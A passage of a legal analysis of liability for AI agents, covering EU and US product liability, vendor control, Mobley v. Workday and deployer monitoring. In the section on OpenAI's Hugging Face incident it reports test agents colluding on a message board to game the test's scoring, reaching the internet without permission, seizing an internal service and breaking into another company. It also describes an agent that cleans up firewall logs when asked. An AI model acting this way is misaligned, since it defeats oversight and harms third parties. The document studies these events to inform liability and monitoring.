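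The suppliers relied on *Robinson* and lost. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*, Judge Abdus-Salaam (2014) upheld a verdict of about $8.8 million. Smith had removed a shield that was already beyond repair, and there was evidence that it had been too weak from the start. The manufacturer knew from field tests that the shield could touch the ground, but never tested how much contact it could withstand. The jury put 67% of the fault on the companies that made, distributed and sold the digger, 30% on Smith and 3% on the friend.

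An alarm that people learn to ignore through ordinary use is more like this shield than Plastic Jewel's gate. The vendor has a stronger defence if the alarm was reliable and the deployer muted it anyway.

Sometimes the deployer has no real choice to make. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the autonomous agents they examined, and a deployer can hardly be at fault for not using a control that doesn't exist. In the United States, the claim against the vendor would be for defective design. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Herbosch counts designs that improve human oversight, such as better user interfaces, as possible alternatives. A working stop button would be an inexpensive example.

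The directive has no rule about stop buttons, so a European court would have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect one. If other legislation requires a product to log its operation and it can't, the court presumes that the product is defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Under Article 7(3), a deployer can't establish a defect solely by pointing to a rival agent with better controls.

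Poor instructions can also make a product defective. Article 7(2)(a) refers to the instructions for installation, use and maintenance, and New York courts recognise inadequate warnings as a type of defect alongside bad design and faulty manufacture. Suppose the wholesaler's agent sends its alerts only to the person who created the account, and the manual never mentions this. If that person leaves the company, nobody receives the alerts. Perhaps the wholesaler should have checked, but the vendor could have prevented the problem by adding a sentence to the manual.

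European and American law differ on how far a warning protects the vendor. Herbosch thinks an American developer may avoid product liability for an agent that seems unsafe by warning adequately of its risks. The warning has to reach the people who use the agent and those who oversee its deployment, rather than the people it might harm. In Europe, under recital 31, no warning can make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A line in the manual telling customers to supervise the agent at all times would therefore not excuse a dangerous design there.

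A European vendor also can't avoid liability by arguing that the agent took the harmful action without being told to. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is responsible for the harm that behaviour causes. This should particularly concern vendors of proactive agents. But it is only a recital, and the injured person still has to prove a defect under the articles. As Herbosch observes of American law, even a good AI agent sometimes produces a wrong result, and one wrong result doesn't prove a defect.

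### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The claim that liability should fall on whoever can prevent harm at the lowest cost comes from the economic analysis of law, which treats liability as a way to give people reasons to take care. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues raise two main questions about liability in *Position*, a paper on AI agents: "Who is best able to prevent harms?" and how much care the law should require.

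Responsibility for the wholesaler's agent may need to be divided, because the alarm and the person on call are separate precautions. Together they reduced the expected loss as much as making the vendor's product 26 times less likely to fail, which seems to favor holding the deployer responsible for both. But suppose the vendor could build a good alarm for $300,000 and spread the cost among 2,000 customers, at $150 each, while a customer building its own would pay $4,000. The vendor could then provide the alarm for much less, although only the wholesaler can arrange for someone to answer it at three in the morning. It would make sense to hold the vendor responsible if the alarm is missing and the wholesaler responsible if nobody answers it.

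The deployer may also know too little to prevent the harm. At one fault every two months, the wholesaler sees six a year. If all 2,000 customers have faults at that rate and report them, the vendor hears of 12,000 a year. The vendor can learn which faults are common, how they begin and how to spot them early, while the wholesaler may be seeing each kind for the first time.

Herbosch regards this information gap as a main reason not to leave the matter to the market. A developer can't fully predict what its agent will do, so it can't fully inform its customers. Without that information, customers can't reliably avoid badly made agents and so force developers to improve them. Herbosch would therefore hold developers strictly liable for the harm their agents cause. He would make exceptions for harm that results from a deployer's informed and voluntary decision, and for agents that bring large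 benefits to people other than those who pay for them. Deployers would be liable for carelessness, and the more they knew, the more care they would have to take.

On that approach, the argument for clearing the vendor is strongest when the deployer ignored a clear alert. A manager who is alerted that the agent has ordered 400 saucepans, against average weekly sales of 12, has nearly all the information needed to make the decision. If the vendor sends only alerts such as an "anomaly score" reaching 0.87, the manager has much less information, and the vendor has a weaker claim that its customer made an informed choice.

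Who suffers the loss also matters. A wholesaler that bears all the losses from its agent's mistakes has a reason to prevent them even if nobody is liable to it, but it has less reason to spend money on preventing injuries to other people unless they can make it pay. An argument for excusing the vendor is therefore incomplete unless the injured person can sue the deployer. Robinson had no such defendant, and the manufacturer that could have made the machine safer for $200 paid nothing.

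In the digger case, by contrast, the jury put most of the fault on the suppliers, even though Smith could have bought a new shield for $40 and fitted it in half an hour. The jury may still have weighed the cost of prevention, since an expert had testified that a tougher shield would have added little to the cost of production. But courts evidently don't look for the one party who could have prevented the harm most cheaply and excuse everyone else.

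### When a defect and the deployer's choice both contribute

Suppose a gas valve is out of stock and the wholesaler's agent orders a cheaper one rated for a lower pressure. The agent is defective because it ignores pressure ratings. It sends an alert about the unusual substitution, but the wholesaler ignores the alert and the valve goes to a restaurant. The valve fails and burns a cook, whose injuries and lost wages come to €30,000.

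Under Article 13(1) of the European Union's directive, a manufacturer whose defective product causes damage owes the victim just as much when a third party's act or omission contributed. The wholesaler is a third party to the cook's claim, so the vendor owes the cook the full €30,000 even if the wholesaler was partly at fault. Recital 55 gives the example of a hacker who exploits a security weakness in a product. The article makes no exception for careless third parties, so the same rule should cover a negligent deployer.

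The vendor can try to recover some of the money from the wholesaler under national law. If a court found the wholesaler two-thirds to blame, the vendor might get back €20,000. If the wholesaler is bankrupt, the vendor bears the whole loss. Article 13(1) therefore protects the cook from the dispute between the two companies and from the risk that one of them can't pay.

Under Article 13(2), a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, helped to cause the damage. If the cook had smelled gas and lit the stove anyway, the vendor might owe less. A vendor might also owe less if its agent injured a self-employed deployer after the deployer's assistant had ignored the alerts. An ignored alert can therefore reduce the deployer's own claim while leaving a stranger's claim intact.

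The deployer's choice therefore protects the vendor only when that choice is the sole cause for which anyone is to blame. If a defect also contributed to the harm, the vendor is liable for the defect and, in the EU, must compensate the victim in full.

American law reaches a similar result less directly. Herbosch describes a case in which Tesla argued that a driver's negligence cleared it of liability for a crash involving a semi-autonomous car. He doubts that this defence will matter much for AI, because American courts can hold a party liable for carelessness that made another party's carelessness possible. He also thinks the defence would reward developers more for designing systems that highlight the deployer's mistakes than for preventing harm. For example, a vendor might design an agent to send hundreds of alerts so that it could later show that it had warned the deployer about the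 one that mattered.

### Losses that the directive leaves out

Most of the damage that business agents do never reaches these questions. Under Article 5, only natural persons, meaning human beings as opposed to companies, have a right to compensation. Article 6 then limits the kinds of damage that count:

| Kind of loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
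| Damage to private property, or to property with both private and business uses | Yes |
| Damage to property used only for business | No |
| Loss of purely private data | Yes |
| Loss of data used for business, even partly | No |
| Financial loss, breach of privacy or discrimination with no other covered damage | No |

The rule for data is stricter than the rule for property. If a defective agent ruined a laptop that a freelance designer used both for work and for watching films, the laptop would be covered. The designer's client files would not be, nor would any other data used for the business, even occasionally. According to the recitals, data is treated more strictly because courts might otherwise face too many claims.

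A company whose agent wipes its own records therefore gets nothing under the directive, even if it can prove that the agent was defective when the vendor sold it. PocketOS, the car rental software company that lost its database, would be in this position if the directive applied to it. The wholesaler could not claim for unwanted saucepans either. A claim over the confidential emails that the inbox agent leaked would have to rest on data protection law or some other basis, because the harm was a breach of privacy. Shambaugh, the Matplotlib maintainer, could not claim for damage to his reputation alone, though the directive does cover medically recognised psychological injury.

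Under the directive, the vendor is not liable for the deployer's own losses, because the deployer is a business, so the timing of the defect and the quality of the monitoring hardly matter. This exclusion is much blunter than the four-step argument, and it applies even when the vendor was entirely to blame and the deployer monitored its agent perfectly.

American product liability has a similar limit. According to Herbosch, it consistently excludes purely economic loss, and negligence law sometimes does too. Product liability would probably not cover the wholesaler's surplus stock, but the exclusion would not apply to the cook's burns.

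The directive does not stop a company from suing the vendor for breach of contract, or for negligence where national law allows it, but the contract may cap what the vendor has to pay. The directive bars contractual limits on a vendor's liability to an injured person like the cook, but not to a company like the wholesaler.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation. The directive would have mattered most to people suing a careless deployer, because these claims usually depend on proving fault.

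### One faulty night, with and without alerts

The gas valve example has two versions, one in which the deployer ignored its alerts and one in which it never received any. In both, the vendor sold the agent after 8 December 2026, the agent bought the wrong valve, and the valve burned the cook.

In the version where the alerts are ignored, the agent reports the substitution within 15 minutes, naming both valves and their pressure ratings. The purchasing manager reads the message on a Friday evening but leaves the agent running because the firm has a sale that weekend. The alarm worked and its message was clear, so the cook can't base a claim against the vendor on the monitoring. The cook has to show instead that a defect caused the agent to choose that valve.

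That may not be difficult, because the vendor sold the agent for buying kitchen equipment, some of which runs on gas, and the public could reasonably expect it to check pressure ratings. If the defect is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, Article 10(4) lets the court presume it, provided the cook shows that a defect is likely. The vendor then owes full compensation despite the manager's decision, and can seek a share from the wholesaler.

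The result changes if the agent was sound when the vendor sold it and the wholesaler later told it to accept the cheapest substitute regardless of the specification. The four-step argument fits this case best. The vendor could argue that the agent had no defect, or that any defect arose after the sale, though it would also have to explain why the agent accepted such an instruction for gas parts. If the vendor's argument succeeds, the cook's claim is against the wholesaler, for giving the instruction and ignoring the alert.

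In the version without alerts, the vendor advertised the alarm as a way to catch unsuitable orders, but a programming error kept it silent, so the manager received no warning. Article 7(2)(i) allows a court to consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" has failed to fulfil that purpose, and recital 33 gives the example of a smoke alarm. If the wholesaler bought the alarm as separate monitoring software, it closely resembles that example. If it came as one feature of a purchasing agent, the vendor could reply that the product's purpose was to buy things. The silent alarm would still count against the agent as a whole, because a court has to consider all the circumstances.

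Liability also depends on why the alerts reached no one. If the wholesaler closed the mailbox that received them, the failure is mainly its own. If the vendor's setup screen let customers finish without naming a recipient, and the manual didn't mention that step, the cook could argue that the design or the instructions were defective. The wholesaler might have found the problem by sending a test alert, but its failure to send one would not reduce what the vendor owes the cook if the product was defective.

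The vendor's best reply would be that a working alarm would not have prevented the burn. If the wholesaler's records show that the manager ignored the previous 40 alerts, the vendor could argue that the manager would have ignored this one too. That argument would not help the vendor if a defect also led to the choice of valve. But if the alarm was the product's only defect, the cook's claim against the vendor could depend on how the wholesaler had responded to alerts on other nights.

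## When the vendor keeps control and can still be liable

The time-of-sale rule suits an AI agent less well than a moulding machine, which its maker no longer controls once it is sold. Most agents run on a model that the vendor or its supplier hosts. The wholesaler's vendor can replace the software overnight, see how customers use it and close an account. This continuing power to update, modify or switch off a product is called retained control. A vendor that still has it two years after the sale can hardly claim to have no responsibility for the agent. This is the strongest objection to holding only the deployer responsible once an agent goes live.

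### The European test for control

Under Article 4(5) of the European Union's product liability directive, a manufacturer has "manufacturer's control" when it supplies a component or an update, modifies the product, or authorises or consents to somebody else doing any of these. It also has control if it can supply software updates, even if it never does. A vendor that hosts its agent will nearly always have that ability, as will one whose agent runs on the customer's computers but checks for a new version each night.

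The definition doesn't mention monitoring a product or shutting it down. A vendor that can read a customer's logs and suspend its account, but can't change the software, would probably fall outside the definition.

Control matters mainly because it limits the defence that a defect arose after the sale. Article 11(2) removes that defence if the manufacturer still had control and the defect came from one of these:

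- a related service, meaning a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions
- software, including updates and upgrades
- the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification, meaning a change after sale large enough that the law may treat whoever made it as the manufacturer.

A hosted language model could count as software or as a related service, and the vendor loses the defence either way.

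Under the directive's rule on missing updates, a vendor that could have repaired a dangerous fault and didn't can't argue that the fault appeared after the sale, although the directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates. But a better version of the same agent doesn't prove that the earlier one was defective, just as a better rival doesn't. The recitals also protect a manufacturer whose customer fails to install a safety update, although that rarely helps a vendor that installs updates itself.

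Control affects a second defence, which covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Article 11(1)(e) refers to knowledge during the period of control as well as at the sale. If researchers learn during the agent's second year how to detect a certain fault, a vendor that still controls the agent probably can't use the defence just because the fault was undetectable in the first year.

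A vendor that loses both defences can still win the case if the injured person fails to prove a defect.

### A silent model update

Suppose the wholesaler bought its agent after 8 December 2026, so the directive applies. One night, the company that supplies the underlying model replaces it with a newer one without telling anyone. The wholesaler needs 48 butane cartridges, which its supplier sells in cases of 12 at €20 a case. The old model would have ordered four cases for €80. The new one treats 48 as the number of cases and orders 576 cartridges for €960. It makes the same mistake with dozens of other goods, and by morning the wholesaler has ordered €18,000 of stock it doesn't need. Every order is below the €5,000 ceiling, so none needs approval.

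When the butane arrives, the storeroom is full and the warehouse staff stack the cases in a corridor beside a heater. A cartridge bursts and burns a delivery driver.

The agent ordered correctly on the day of the sale, but that wouldn't help the vendor against the driver, because the defect came from software within the vendor's control. The vendor could supply updates itself, and it had arguably also consented to the model developer's change if its contract allowed such changes. It doesn't matter that the vendor knew nothing about the update that night. The vendor's better argument is that ordering too much stock is a commercial nuisance, not a lack of safety. A court might accept that for ladles, but it would be less likely to accept it for a twelvefold order of pressurised gas.

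The driver could also sue the model developer, as the manufacturer of a defective component. Under Article 12(1), each company could be liable for the whole sum. The model developer would not be liable if it proved that the agent's design caused the defect. For example, the agent might have given the model the number 48 without stating whether it meant cartridges or cases, and the old model happened to use the right unit. In that case the agent was defective from the start, so the vendor could not argue that the defect arose later.

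The careless stacking doesn't reduce what either company owes the driver, just as the ignored alert didn't reduce what the vendor owed the cook. The driver could also sue the wholesaler for negligence.

The directive doesn't cover the wholesaler's own €18,000 loss, so the wholesaler has to seek compensation under its contract with the vendor. It made no operational decision on Tuesday night, because it didn't know anything had changed. If the purchasing manager sees the orders on Wednesday morning and leaves the agent running, Wednesday night's surplus is much harder to blame on the vendor, even though the same update caused it.

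The update also reaches every other customer at once. If the vendor has 2,000 customers and each takes 12 hours to notice the problem, their agents run with the fault for a combined 24,000 hours. If the vendor spotted the jump in orders and restored the old model within an hour, it would prevent 22,000 of those hours. No single customer could do that for the others, so the vendor is usually the party that can prevent harm from updates at the lowest cost.

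### Duties that continue after the sale

Some laws require vendors to act after a sale even if no one has been hurt. The EU AI Act imposes two such duties on vendors (it calls them "providers") of "high-risk" systems. High-risk systems include software for hiring and for assessing people's credit, but would not normally include an agent that buys kitchen equipment.

Article 72 requires the provider to have a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its life, and to use the data to check whether the system still complies with the Act. The provider doesn't have to watch each customer's system in real time. Much of the data may come from deployers, who have their own monitoring duties.

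Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. The provider doesn't have to disable a compliant system just because one customer ignores the alerts.

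Both articles can help an injured person with a claim under the product liability directive, though neither gives that person a right to compensation. A court takes any recall into account when it decides whether a product was defective, and a breach of the Act's safety requirements can lead the court to presume a defect.

American law approaches the matter through warnings. Under section 10 of the Third Restatement, a seller can be liable for failing to warn customers of a danger after the sale if a reasonable seller would have done so. That depends on four conditions:

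- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people to warn, who probably don't know about the risk.
- It can reach them, and they can act on the warning.
- The risk is great enough to justify the cost of warning them.

A vendor that hosts an agent can warn every customer by email or with an on-screen notice, whereas a company that sold meat grinders through shops thirty years ago may not know who owns them now. A dispute over the vendor's failure to warn would therefore mostly be about what it knew and how serious the risk was.

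The duty doesn't normally extend to repairing or recalling the product. Section 11 makes a seller liable for not recalling a product only if the government ordered the recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. The section dates from when a recall meant retrieving machines from customers. A vendor might be able to restore an earlier model in a few minutes, and courts haven't settled whether being able to do this so easily should create a duty to do it. States also differ on whether sellers have any duty to warn after a sale.

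New York's highest court has held that a manufacturer could be liable for not warning about the danger of removing a safety guard, even where *Robinson* barred a claim about the design. The case, *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), concerned a meat grinder without its guard. A vendor that knows its customers routinely mute an alarm might therefore need to tell them what can happen when they do.

### Mobley v. Workday

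A vendor can also become liable by doing a job that the law expects its customer to do. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He sued Workday for discrimination, although it had never been his prospective employer.

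Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims proceed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal discrimination laws count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. An agent here means a person or company that acts on the employer's behalf, not an AI agent. Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. She rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley hadn't adequately alleged that Workday finds workers for employers.

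Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that builds a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the knowledge of the employers using it. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer could succeed only if the employer knew. If the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be, and Lin read the words "any agent" as preventing that outcome. It made no difference to her whether software or a person reading applications did the work.

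Her ruling depended on an allegation that Workday's software took part in the decisions and didn't merely apply criteria that employers had set. That distinction could matter for other AI products. An agent that follows an employer's instruction to reject every applicant without a driving licence is applying the employer's rule, whereas one that judges which applicants look promising is doing part of the employer's job. But Lin was interpreting discrimination laws, so the wholesaler couldn't use her reasoning to make its vendor pay for surplus stock.

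The case has continued without a finding on whether Workday discriminated against anyone. In June 2026, Lin mostly refused to dismiss the revised lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities by using signs such as gaps in employment. She also held that California's discrimination law could cover applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its headquarters there. Workday replied that its tools don't make hiring decisions and look only at qualifications.

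The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed collectively, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday filed two requests on 10 November 2026, asking Lin to break up that group and not to allow other groups that could include millions of applicants. Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argued that a court would have to examine each job separately because each customer chooses whether to switch on the screening features and how to configure them.

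This argument rests on the deployer's choices, and Workday offers some evidence for it. It says applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Most applicants for most jobs are rejected or get no reply anyway, so this is weak evidence about what the software does, though better evidence that many members of the group may never have encountered it. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

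### When the developer runs the agent itself

A company that runs an agent it built keeps control of it. Under Article 4(10)(c) of the directive, anyone who develops a product for their own use counts as a manufacturer. If the wholesaler's own programmers had built the purchasing agent, the wholesaler would have to compensate the burned driver for harm caused by a defect, even without proof of carelessness. It couldn't avoid liability by arguing that its own later update caused the defect.

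OpenAI both developed and operated the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. No customer had deployed the agents, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' conduct over a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. It was conducted for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, used an improvised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack, according to a summary by Greenblatt. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it. The investigation didn't assess how well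 OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the evidence on supervision comes mainly from the company.

OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the test and advised that they didn't need to stop it |
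| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken over an internal software service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | Security tests resumed, with new restrictions |
| 19 July | Another alert led staff to start stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | Staff connected the activity to Hugging Face, informed the company and blocked the test entirely |
| 23 July | Staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of models |
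| 29 July | Staff shut down a remaining copy that they had since identified |

The agents got back onto the internet the day after the tests resumed and compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The test runs continued for about six days after the main intrusion.

During these tests, OpenAI watched its network for signs of an attack but did not monitor the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, although it already did so for most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. The one on 27 June led staff to the right test, but they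 did not stop it in response.

It's less clear that stopping the test on 27 June would have prevented the attack. OpenAI interrupted the agents' activity on 5 July but restarted the tests two days later, and the agents found another way out. Some had trained while the message board was available, so a brief pause would not have removed the habit. Resuming the tests may have mattered more than not stopping them in June. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, even though a team had seen an agent using it in May.

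OpenAI had also removed protections that its customers get, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The comparison shows how much the risk depended on how OpenAI ran the models, and not only on the models themselves.

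OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. In its shorter account, published the same day, it wrote "should have", which is closer to an admission of carelessness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had already demanded documents from the company that week.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and later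 admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

California's allegations are therefore mostly about OpenAI's operational decisions. The state doesn't have to show that anyone bought a defective product, which would be difficult because OpenAI never sold the main model. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the safeguards it has added since July.

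The warnings in May and June support California's claim that OpenAI could have foreseen trouble, though not necessarily an attack on this scale. The two sides disagree about how OpenAI learned that it had lost control. California says OpenAI claims to have found out only when Hugging Face told it. According to OpenAI's published timeline, its own alert came first, and it then informed Hugging Face, which had disclosed on 16 July an intrusion by an unknown attacker. This could affect how a court judges OpenAI's monitoring, but in both accounts nobody stopped the agents until days after the break-in.

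### Where the vendor's control ends

OpenAI controlled both the models and how they ran, so it has no deployer to blame. An ordinary vendor, which controls less, is responsible for the software, updates and services it still controls, and sometimes for work it has taken over from its customers, but not for everything customers do with the product. If the wholesaler tells an agent that works properly to buy the cheapest gas valve regardless of its pressure rating, the vendor's ability to issue updates doesn't by itself make the agent defective.

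Settings are a harder case. Under Article 4(5), someone else's change is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised or consented to it. When the wholesaler switches off approvals on a settings page that the vendor designed, the wholesaler could argue that the vendor authorised the change. The vendor would reply that choosing a setting is using the product, not modifying it. No court has decided the point, but a vendor has more reason to worry if it offers a switch that turns off every safeguard.

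A general duty to stop customers from running their agents badly would demand far more. If 2,000 customers each ran one agent that took 40 actions an hour, the vendor would have to check 80,000 actions an hour, often without knowing what the customer wanted. A large order of butane might be a mistake, or the wholesaler might have won a contract to supply a food festival. The vendor would also have to read its customers' business correspondence, which many would refuse to allow.

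Those objections are much weaker once the vendor knows about a specific danger. If a customer reports that the agent is ordering gas valves with the wrong pressure rating, the vendor doesn't need to search anyone's logs to find the problem. It can check whether the fault affects other customers and correct it or warn them the same day.

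## What a deployer must monitor, and the limits of human oversight

The deployer can usually tell better than the vendor whether a large order is a mistake, but only if somebody there notices the order. To monitor an agent, the deployer has to record what it does, choose which signals to watch, set the level at which each triggers an alert, assign somebody to read the alerts, and give that person the power to act on them.

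### From a log to a decision

Recording fails if the log omits the harmful actions. An agent's tools often run outside the deployer's monitoring, so the log may show that the agent called a tool but not what the tool did.

A complete log can mislead too. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other government agencies, describes a hypothetical procurement agent much like the wholesaler's. The organisation gave it broad access to money, email and contracts, and checked its permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. In the log, this looks like a trusted agent doing its usual job. In another scenario, a malicious employee asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs,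 and it does both. The agencies therefore recommend that agents have no power to write to logs, and that a person review any request to delete one.

Choosing which signals to monitor takes knowledge of the business. When the silent model update made the wholesaler's agent order 576 butane cartridges instead of 48, an alert on orders above €5,000 would not have gone off, because the order cost €960. An alert on quantities far above a product's usual weekly sales would have caught the error, as would an alert on total spending per night, which reached €18,000. The agent's own summary is a poor signal, since an agent that confuses cases with cartridges would report the order as correct.

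The alert threshold is a compromise between false alarms and delay in detecting faults. The wholesaler's agent takes 960 actions a day, or 57,600 in two months, and develops about one fault in that time. A sensitive alarm that flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones would produce about 576 false alerts for every fault, which would take staff 29 hours to review at three minutes each. A stricter alarm that flags half of the harmful actions and 0.1% of the harmless ones would produce about 58, which would take 3 hours.

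The strict alarm is only slightly slower. A faulty agent takes about four harmful actions an hour, so the sensitive alarm would go off after 17 minutes on average and the strict one after 30. At the losses assumed in the exposure-window model, the extra 13 minutes would cost about $36 per fault. But the strict alarm would be a bad choice for changes to suppliers' bank details, because there may be only one harmful action and the alarm has a 50% chance of missing it.

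Somebody also has to be on duty to read the alerts. If only the purchasing manager receives them and works 45 hours a week, nobody is on duty to read them 73% of the time. If each of the other four steps works 95% of the time, independently of the rest, the wholesaler would respond promptly to only 22% of faults. Perfecting those four steps would raise the figure to 27%, while leaving them unchanged and having someone on duty 95% of the time would raise it to 77%. Better logging software would therefore help much less than a night rota, though it is easier to buy.

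Finally, the person reading the alerts needs a working login, permission to stop the agent and enough information to decide. OpenAI's on-call staff traced the 27 June alert to the right test but still advised that there was no need to stop it. At the wholesaler, a night worker who can switch the agent off might hesitate to do so for fear of ruining a weekend sale over a false alarm. A written rule that staff may stop the agent first and ask the manager afterwards would remove much of that fear.

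### Checking before, during and after an action

A person can approve an action before the agent takes it, supervise the agent while it works, or review the record later. Each catches different harms:

| When a person checks | Harms it can catch | Harms it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Single serious acts, such as deleting a database or changing a supplier's bank details | Many small acts that fall below the approval limit |
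| While the agent works | Faults that repeat or build up, such as a night of surplus orders | Acts that finish within seconds |
| Afterwards | Patterns across many cases, such as unfair treatment of one group of job applicants | Anything that nobody can undo by then |

Of the three, only approval could have stopped the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, but it doesn't scale. If the wholesaler's manager spent one minute approving each of the agent's 960 daily actions, the work would take 16 hours a day. Lowering the ceiling for unapproved orders from €5,000 to €500 would have sent the €960 butane order to the manager while still letting the agent place small orders without approval.

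Reviewing actions afterwards takes much less time, because the reviewer can check a sample. Suppose the manager checks a random tenth of the agent's actions each morning. If a fault ran for 12 hours overnight and produced about 48 harmful actions, the chance that the sample would include none of them is less than 1%. If there was only one harmful action, the chance of missing it is 90%. Sampling therefore finds persistent faults with little review time but usually misses isolated ones, and it happens too late to prevent the first losses.

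Review can also reveal harms that are invisible in any single case. For example, a recruitment agent might reject older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones. An approver reading one rejection letter may find it reasonable, and only a comparison of hundreds of decisions would show the pattern.

### The advice of six government agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate's partners on the guidance were two American agencies and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. One of those agencies, CISA (2026), announced the guidance on 1 May. It covers developers and vendors as well as deployers, and is mainly about security.

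The agencies' most restrictive advice is about which jobs to give an agent in the first place. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never granting broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether a simpler solution would do, or whether the organisation could drop a low-value process altogether. A deployer that does use an agent should start with limited access and widen it gradually, taking some back if the agent fails. Once the agent is running, they advise deployers to:

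- monitor its internal processes, tool calls and changes of permission, as well as its outputs
- compare its behaviour with rules or a normal baseline, and have unusual patterns trigger an alert or a pause
- require human approval before actions that have a high impact, with people deciding which actions those are
- assign responsibility for errors, and define who is legally accountable and who owns the risk
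- limit how much the agent can do in a given time, and interrupt long-running tasks.

The wholesaler's small orders of saucepans would probably pass the test for low-risk work. Letting the agent change suppliers' bank details would not.

The agencies concede that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that logs are often so long and repetitive that useful signals are hard to extract. They still recommend comprehensive logs, along with storage-efficient methods and automated analysis, but they give no figures for how many alerts one person can handle or how quickly someone should respond. Their advice to restrict agents to low-risk tasks is more useful to a small firm than the long list of monitoring measures, because it reduces the harm the firm has to watch for.

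None of this is legally binding, but a court deciding whether a deployer took reasonable care might consider it, because it gives deployers clear notice of the risks.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will make some monitoring compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The vendor must build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely.

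The European Commission's online text of *Article 26* gives the deployer's duties. A deployer must:

- take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the vendor's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system on the basis of the instructions
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
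- suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and inform the vendor or distributor and the authorities without undue delay
- report a serious incident immediately, first to the vendor and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

Nobody has to comply with either article yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them:

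| Type of system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of how people use it, for example in recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

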